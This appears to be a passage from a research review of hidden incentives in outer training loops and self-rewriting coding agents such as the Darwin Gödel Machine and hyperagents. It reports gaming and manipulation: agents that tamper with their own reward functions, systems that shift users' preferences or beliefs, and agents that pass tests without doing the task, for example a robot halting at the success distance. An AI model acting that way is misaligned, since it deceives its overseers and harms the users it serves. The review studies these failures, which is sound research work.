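The result depends on an unusual start. The experimenters gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row, for a reward of −0.5, and set the initial previous action to "cooperate". With this start, 10 of 30 agents learned mainly to cooperate, whereas every agent learned to defect without such a start. Some were still mainly cooperating after 50,000 steps, although this does not prove they would continue forever.

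The controls show that each mechanism can produce cooperation by itself, but they do not measure how much each contributed in the runs with population-based training.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next agent to use that copy, so cooperation no longer gives an agent an advantage over its competitors. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

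In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also kept any Q-learning agent from cooperating more than half the time.

It did not work in a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network, trained to predict which article the user will click, chooses the top article. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in that article. They also become more interested in articles of that kind, which models the finding that people are more likely to believe claims they have seen before.

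Every 10 steps, population-based training copied the networks with the most accurate predictions but did not change their meta-parameters. Over 20 trials, it raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained on the service.

Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy and found that population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did at low accuracy, but more once accuracy exceeded 60 percent. They suggest that only strong learners can respond to the incentive to change users. But a narrower group of users is also easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the changes. A cleaner test would select networks by their accuracy on a fixed sample of users. If the users still changed as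 fast, selection for changing them could not be the cause.

Context swapping made no significant difference to these changes under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The copies of the service started with the same users but developed differently, so a network suited to one copy might predict poorly in the next.

### How far the toy tests reach

The experimenters built the incentive into all three environments. The tests establish that changing the training procedure alone can make a learner respond to an incentive it previously ignored. They do not show how common such incentives are in real systems, or whether an outer loop would find them among many others. The unit tests are so simple that a learner can easily exploit an incentive once it is revealed. In a complicated environment, a learner might ignore the same incentive only because it had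 not yet learned how to exploit it.

Later work on population-based training shows that how often selection happens affects which agents survive, though it did not test for hidden incentives. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that frequent selection favors agents with low learning rates and little exploration, because these agents quickly refine what already works. Agents that might have found something better with more time get replaced first. The decline in learning rates and exploration reinforces itself, like the falling mutation rates in Clune and colleagues' digital organisms. Repeated copying also makes the agents more alike.

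Their remedy divides 32 agents into four groups that select at different frequencies, the slowest 50 times less often than the fastest. If an agent in a fast group does worse than one in a slower group, it may copy that agent's weights and meta-parameters. Slower groups copy only weights from faster ones, to avoid picking up settings that favor short-term gains. On simulated control tasks, agents trained this way earned significantly more reward in the long run than those trained with earlier versions of population-based training.

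Frequent selection encouraged cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but short-sighted settings in these control tasks. These results are compatible because selection can favor a trait only if its benefits appear before competitors replace the agents that have it. Cooperation brings its benefit at the next step, while a high learning rate may take many millions of steps to help.

### Agents that can change their own reward function

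An agent's actions can also affect how it gets rewarded. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study reward-function tampering, in which an agent inappropriately changes its reward function or the feedback used to train it (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds across a grid toward a goal area. One cell sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. Stepping on either cell switches its value between −1 and 1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial values mistakenly favor rocks. A user corrects the values if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both values to 1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

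A causal diagram shows why an agent might influence its own reward function. The route the designers intended runs from the agent's action to the next state of the world, and from that state to the reward. A second route runs from the action to the next reward function, and from there to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. Even then, the incentive may be absent because the effect along that path could be zero.

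One remedy is to score all future states by the current reward function, as the realistic and ignorant agents described earlier do. The next reward function can then affect the score only indirectly:

action → next reward function → next action → later state → score

A realistic agent anticipates this path and so protects its reward function, while an ignorant agent leaves the path out of its plans. In the example, these two designs and the ordinary agent behave differently:

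| Design | Treatment of the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Sets both values to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and anticipates changes | Avoids the user and both cells | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | Lets the user correct the values | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes does best here because the initial function was wrong. It would also have no reason to protect a correct function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA may anticipate them. The whisky and interruption tests gave results consistent with this.

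The remedy relies on the reward function being private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, an agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate, as in the earlier example of the thief.

In another design, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. In the grid, it would visit the user as soon as possible if it knew the corrections were trustworthy. But it might also get information by harmful means, such as interrogating the user by force. If it started with wrong assumptions about how people give feedback, it might ignore a valid correction.

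These results concern what a single agent plans to achieve and do not cover an outer loop that selects among many agents. If one agent's route happened to cross a reward cell and raise its observed reward, selection on that reward could favor its policy, even if the agent had no reason of its own to tamper. This is a conjecture based on the unit tests, in which an outer loop rewarded behavior that the inner loop discouraged.

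### When the reward comes from people

People's preferences can change too, sometimes because of the system that serves them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each action change both the world and the person's reward function. A person may then disagree with their earlier or later selves about which action was best.

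In one example, a program can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his original preferences, seeing them is worth −100, but once he believes in them, each further showing is worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each step counts by Bob's preferences at that moment, *n* showings have a total value of

$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2)$$

A program that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone. If it plans two steps ahead, it is indifferent, and if it plans three or more, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where one reward function can change irreversibly into another. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, a program that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

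A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait raises a user's immediate interest but reduces later trust. A program that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. An outer loop that lengthens the horizon could therefore discourage clickbait but also encourage the program to change Bob's beliefs.

Designers could instead change whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a weakness in each:

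| Whose preferences judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | Cannot help the person develop better preferences, and can still allow harmful influence |
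| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May prevent the system from doing much at all |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Allows harmful influence with immediate benefits |
| One version chosen as correct | Requires someone to decide which version is correct |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | May allow only inaction |

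A program that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In another example, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate the life. A program that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 per step as measured by his new preferences.

The last rule in the table prevents such outcomes by requiring that every version of the person like the program's behavior at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues reach these results even though they assume the system knows every possible reward function and how each action would change the person's reward function. A real system would have to learn these things from people whose preferences it may already be changing.

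## Do coding agents that rewrite themselves get better at improving themselves?

Population-based training copies successful learners and changes their settings at random. Some recent coding agents go further and rewrite their own programs. Such an agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of steps. Developers can also retrain the model, but Ren and colleagues point out that changes to the scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse. Most self-rewriting agents therefore edit the scaffold and leave the model's weights unchanged.

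Rewriting a scaffold is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at rewriting itself. But a rising score on programming tasks does not establish this, because useful changes can accumulate even if the agent never gets better at making them.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They started with a single agent, built on an unchanging copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. An archive holds this agent and its working descendants. Each cycle produces one new agent:

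1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A reasoning model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

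Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for picking parents. If an agent solves a share *s* of its tasks and has *c* children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}$$

When the next parent is chosen, an agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children is about as likely to be picked as a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. The agents cannot change this selection rule, the tests, the language model or the instructions for proposing improvements.

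After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20 percent for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The evolved agents could edit selected lines instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a system that discarded such agents would have missed it.

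Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested versions that each lacked one feature. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Initial agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the public logs contain only one run per benchmark for each of the full system, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive, so chance may explain part of the differences between their scores.

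The evolved scaffolds also helped with other models and benchmarks, though not equally. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the initial agent. It also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent, however, had evolved with o3-mini, and with either of two Claude models instead, it beat the initial agent by less than 1.5 percentage points. Much of its earlier gain may have come from fitting the scaffold to o3-mini.

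In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Since all the versions were tested on the same benchmark, this casts more doubt on their absolute scores than on the differences between them, unless some agents evolved to fit the flaws.

### What the systems can edit

An earlier system, described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), applies a program for improving code to itself. The program, called an improver, receives a measure of quality, some code and a language model *L*, and returns new code. STOP gives it its own code:

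$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\; I_{t-1},\; L)$$

Here *û* measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to ordinary tasks, so STOP selects directly for the ability to improve other programs. It relies on the intuition that an improver good at this will also be good at improving itself, and that selecting for one good round of improvement will lead to several.

In *Gödel Agent* (2024), the agent rewrites its own logic in pursuit of a high-level goal and also has to write all its code for the task. The experiments aimed only to show that this is feasible. The paper warns that an agent might become too complex to understand itself and so become unable to change itself further, but it does not investigate when this would happen.

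The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that whatever makes an agent better at its tasks also makes it better at modifying itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that this assumption would fail for an agent that practices writing poetry, since better poetry doesn't make it better at editing code. Their system is a single program containing a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

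| System | Editable | Fixed | How versions compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | Language model and measure of quality | By how much they improve other programs |
| Gödel Agent | The agent's logic and task code | High-level goal | No archive; the agent continues from its current version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, proposal instructions, tests and choice of parents | By their own scores and number of children |
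| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model and search procedure | By the success of their descendants |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Language model, tests and choice of parents | As in the Darwin Gödel Machine |

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let hyperagents change how the system picks parents. They kept this rule fixed in their main experiments to isolate the effect of self-modification.

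### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score may be a poor starting point for further improvement. Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of its tasks, but its descendants average 40 percent. Agent B solves 40 percent, and its descendants average 55 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A if both had the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, would favor B.

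*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measure, called clade-level metaproductivity, credits an early change for the later improvements it made possible, as the success-story algorithm does.

The system must also decide how much weight to give a small clade's record. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each clade from the rates that fit its record, then expands the clade with the highest draw. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, a clade with 4 successes in 10 attempts will beat one with 50 in 100 a little over a quarter of the time. A clade with 40 successes in 100 attempts would beat the one with 50 in 100 only about 8 percent of the time. The search therefore still tries clades whose success rates are uncertain, but gradually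 stops expanding those that keep failing.

Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would provably be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. As in Wang's 2018 simulation, the difficulty is obtaining the measure. Its true value covers descendants that do not exist yet, but the system has data only on those it has already created.

A clade can also do well because its founder did. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, when one agent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average, according to He's analysis of the logs. Children inherit most of their parent's program, so a parent can have high-scoring descendants without being good at editing.

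### Changing the editor as well as the agent

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested hyperagents on two kinds of work at once. The agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, and they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot, they practiced on rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write a reward that would make it raise its body as high as possible.

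Each method had five runs of 100 cycles. The table gives the median test scores.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Initial meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every version except the one people had adapted to the two tasks. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always led the robot to jump, while those from the adapted version often led it only to stand tall.

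Scores of zero exaggerate some of these differences. The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it answered in the wrong format, so the early gains partly reflect learning the format. An agent that failed a short preliminary test on either task also received zero on the remaining questions for both tasks.

Letting the agents edit more of the process gave no clear advantage on Polyglot, the benchmark where the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption fits best. Hyperagents rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain of 18.3 points, while the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.5 points.

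### Comparing improvers from the same start

Comparing the run with a version that has a fixed meta agent shows that changing the meta agent helped over the run as a whole. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that such a comparison cannot establish that a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the two runs soon work on different agents, and some agents are easier to improve than others.

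In their example, agents A and B both score zero. Any improver that starts from A gains 0.1, and any that starts from B gains 0.8. If we observe an early improver working on A and a later one working on B, the later one seems better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Repeating the same experiment would not reveal the mistake.

Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, and then compares the successors they produce. Few studies have done this, but *Hyperagents* reports a version of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took evolved hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it edit the task agent for 50 cycles, and measured the gain in test score:

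| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0 | 0 to 0.130 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.100 | 0 to 0.560 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows differ only in the meta agent, so comparing them amounts to a swap test. The original transfer experiment moved both parts together, so the audit by Chen and colleagues, whose search ended on 17 October 2026, did not count it as a swap test. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November separates the two parts, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when transferred in the same way.

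The evolved meta agents had added code that compared average scores across recent versions. They also kept notes on which changes had worked, where earlier ones had overcorrected and what to try next. These tools are useful for many kinds of tasks, which may explain why they transferred.

This is good evidence that an agent can become better at improving programs, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The initial task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, and the initial meta agent usually failed to fix this within 50 cycles. A test that started with a working grader would show how much the evolved meta agent could improve beyond fixing the format. The experimenters also chose one hyperagent from each earlier run based on the gains its descendants had made, so the result applies to selected improvers rather than typical ones.

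The evolved hyperagents' large initial advantage as improvers did not clearly persist. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 cycles, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the initial one reached 0.610. The difference was not significant, although a ceiling on performance could hide some of the remaining advantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

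Other comparisons from the same start, which Chen and colleagues collected, gave mixed results:

- STOP's self-improved improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
- In MetaRSI, an updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, compared with 4.9 for the original improver.
- In AIDE², an agent discovered by the system and one designed by people ended at 0.780 and 0.782 when each served as the improver in three runs. The experimenters called the result inconclusive.

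### What the published evidence covers

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies with working improvement loops, 90 of which described their systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty percent of those 90 tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to select it. Only 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results outside the development process.

Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced agents that were better at improving themselves. Twenty-three of them reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared how well earlier and later versions made improvements when given the same starting point and equal budgets.

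A language model helped classify these studies and made many mistakes. A third reader settled 177 disagreements between the model-assisted classifications and a human's independent classifications of a random sample, and sided with the human in 174. In that sample, only 45 percent of the self-described recursive systems had a test that was independent of selection, and 14 percent had repeated runs checked with such a test. The main figures may therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is. The survey also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, although a set of 20 established studies showed a similar pattern.

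Relying on a single run is risky because results vary. In Athanor, a system that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the first evaluation of a promising candidate exceeded the average of later evaluations in 19 of 23 cases. On a benchmark for agents that improve training data, 78 percent of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse one. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also mentions earlier reports that task order can affect the outcome.

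### How much could selection explain?

Selecting the highest of many noisy scores makes a system appear to improve even when it hasn't. Suppose a system proposes 99 useless changes, tests each one, and accepts any change that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues show that the system will accept about four on average if the errors in the scores are independent. Similarly, a few useless tags survive by luck on a success-story stack.

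Even if no version is actually better than the first, the best score will exceed the initial one by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. For an agent that solves half of its tasks and faces 60 at a time, one standard deviation is about 6.5 points, so it would appear to gain about 16 points. The effect can be smaller in practice because every version faces the same tasks, which makes their errors partly correlated. Retesting the top-scoring version on new tasks would show that it had not improved.

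Selection can also produce real progress from edits that are useless on average, as long as some help and others harm. One analysis tested whether this could account for the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. Of 58 tasks, a typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about 7 and broke about 6, and the average change in score was 1.1 points. The analysis estimated how much the edits varied, how often they produced working agents and how noisy the scores were, then simulated the runs with edits whose average effect was exactly zero.

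| Version | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Initial agent writes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The simulation used settings from the same runs, so the close match is not an independent prediction. The simulation shows that selecting among edits with no average benefit would be enough to explain the scores, but does not rule out other explanations.

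In the SWE-bench run, the average change in score from parent to child also did not increase with the parent's score. But when agents edited themselves, the share of attempts that produced a working child rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second. When the initial agent made every edit, that share fell from 42 to 23 percent, perhaps because the later agents' code had become less familiar to it.

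The agents therefore got better at changing their code without breaking it, which is one part of self-improvement. A higher share of working children leaves more candidates to select from. But this progress is limited because 43 percent of children worked at the start, so even an agent that never broke its code would produce only 2.3 times as many working children per attempt.

### Do agents learn from the failures they see?

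The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its reasoning model one of the parent agent's failures to look at. If this feedback guides the edit, the child agent should fix that failure more often than the parent's other failures. The system picks the failure at random from those available, so this comparison works like a randomized experiment.

The children repaired the chosen failure in 12 of 145 edits (8.3 percent), while about 16 repairs would be expected if the choice made no difference. The repair rate for the other failures was 11.6 percent, but the difference was not significant. The comparison had an 89 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely.

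The feedback could still be useful, because the instructions ask for a general improvement, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure would repair them all equally often. But He also found that the failures had little influence on the wording of the proposals. Early in the run, three failures from two projects led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines.

Feedback had a clearer effect in controlled experiments with small language models. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B followed short written instructions to answer 180 questions. It then received one of its mistakes, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. The new instructions fixed that mistake 52 percent of the time and the other mistakes 27 percent of the time. Yet the overall score fell by 19 points on average, partly because many revisions changed a line that limited the length of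 answers and set their format. Scoring answers more leniently and allowing longer ones recovered about half the loss.

When the experimenters planted wrong rules in the instructions, the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points. The model had a specific fault to remove, which had caused many of its mistakes. Even then, it sometimes misidentified the problem. One planted rule required counts to be written as words. The model made 12 revisions after failures caused by this rule, and none neutralized it. In half of these cases, the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, although it had followed it.

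A second experiment protected the formatting line and measured the results on new questions. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a mistake when it saw that mistake instead of a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was about 7 points and not significant. Repairing the mistake it was shown did not reliably raise a model's score on new questions. Scores rose mainly when the failures had an identifiable cause that the model could fix.

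### Passing the test without doing the task

A self-improving system can also find changes that pass its tests without doing what its designers wanted. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted a new skill only if it passed several tests, including one on a task the system had not practiced. The robot still never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One test counted an object as reached if the robot came within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

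Language models used as judges can fail in a similar way. In one self-play study, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20 percent. Judges built on other models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using a different judge does not guarantee an independent check. Neither does using new test questions if the judge makes the same mistakes on them.

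In other cases the agents overfit their development tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding system, raised its score on 60 development tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used. In the same comparison, an agent evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of these benchmarks.

Both groups that built on the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive ran their agents in isolated environments with limits on time and resources. The agents in the hyperagent experiments had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that this prevents test leaks but does not stop agents from exploiting the training score. The fixed tests and selection rule restrict self-modification, though they make the results easier to interpret and the system safer.

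### AI systems that help build AI

Companies also use AI to improve models whose weights can change. Jiang and colleagues describe such a process at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan. They wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which handled customer service, with a smaller model of their own.

The model first trained on past conversations, then repeatedly learned from its own failures. It made a new attempt at the first wrong decision in a conversation, with a copy of the model that had seen an explanation of the error and a verified correction as its teacher. After training, a new version had to match the deployed one in simulations and inspections, do well in an online comparison with GPT-5.4 and get a person's approval.

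| Measure | After initial training | After five cycles | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which inspection found a failure | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| User satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | – |

Accuracy in the simulations rose only from 93.0 to 94.1 percent and remained below GPT-5.4's. The initial training had made the model finish more simulated cases but also produce more confirmed failures, so the later cycles repaired some of that damage as well as adding new ability.

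The company's figures show that its customer-service model improved, but not that the process for improving it did. An external frontier model found the failures, identified their causes and produced the corrections. Staff fixed faults outside the model, and the model did not redesign the training procedure. Training and evaluation used separate cases, but both involved inspection, so a systematic error in the inspections could have affected the model's training and its score. User satisfaction is a more independent check.

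The larger feedback loop includes all of AI research, with its people, computing power and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues have an economic model with a threshold close to Burtsev's. They concluded in September 2026 that this feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.
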